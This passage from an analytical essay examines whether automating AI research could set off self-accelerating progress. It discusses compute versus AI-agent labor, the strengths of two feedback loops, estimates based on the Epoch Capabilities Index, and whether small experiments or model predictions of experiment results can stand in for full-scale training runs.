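Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to growth in its research compute. This explanation overlaps with the one based on AI labor, because a laboratory with more chips can run more agents as well as more experiments. An elasticity would show whether the extra chips helped more with agents or with experiments, but neither account includes one.

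*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, 2026) tracks two feedback loops instead of choosing a single elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. In the first loop, better algorithms make the next improvement easier or harder to find. In the second, better algorithms make models more capable, which helps with research. The strength of each link in a loop is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of its links. With no extra chips or staff, progress keeps accelerating only if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

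For example, suppose the first loop has a strength of 0.5. In the second, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes models 0.6% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%. The total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, so progress would slow unless the laboratory added people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho and colleagues built from many different tests. They calculated that each additional point would have to make AI research 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 2.4, and a 15% gain multiplies it by 4.0. They also see signs that the gain is growing, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon. They list possible obstacles,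 including shortages of compute for experiments, data, and the human judgment that agents lack.

In practice, a laboratory can also add chips. If it doubles both its agents and its experiments, output in the formula above doubles at any elasticity. *From AGI to ASI* points out that building data centers adds researchers much faster than educating people does. An elasticity below 1 would therefore make the pace of research depend on the pace of chip purchases, but it would not stop research. It would matter most to forecasts in which software improves explosively within months, before anybody can build more chips.

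The conclusion of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) depends on a question similar to Whitfill and Wu's. The limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Many innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed only a few chips, which suggests that small experiments are often enough. But small experiments could mislead if a technique's gains grow with scale, as in Davidson's example.

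AI agents could reduce the need for large experiments by getting better at predicting their results. Whitfill and Wu note that if a laboratory can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the full size, it can do a thousand of them with the compute of one full-size run. Their conclusions don't change if this skill stays constant, but agents might improve it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that each score will equal the last one and the accuracy that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of it by about October 2030. However, each of those experiments ran on a single chip, and models can learn from many inexpensive runs of that kind. Full-size training runs are so expensive that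 there are far fewer results to learn from.
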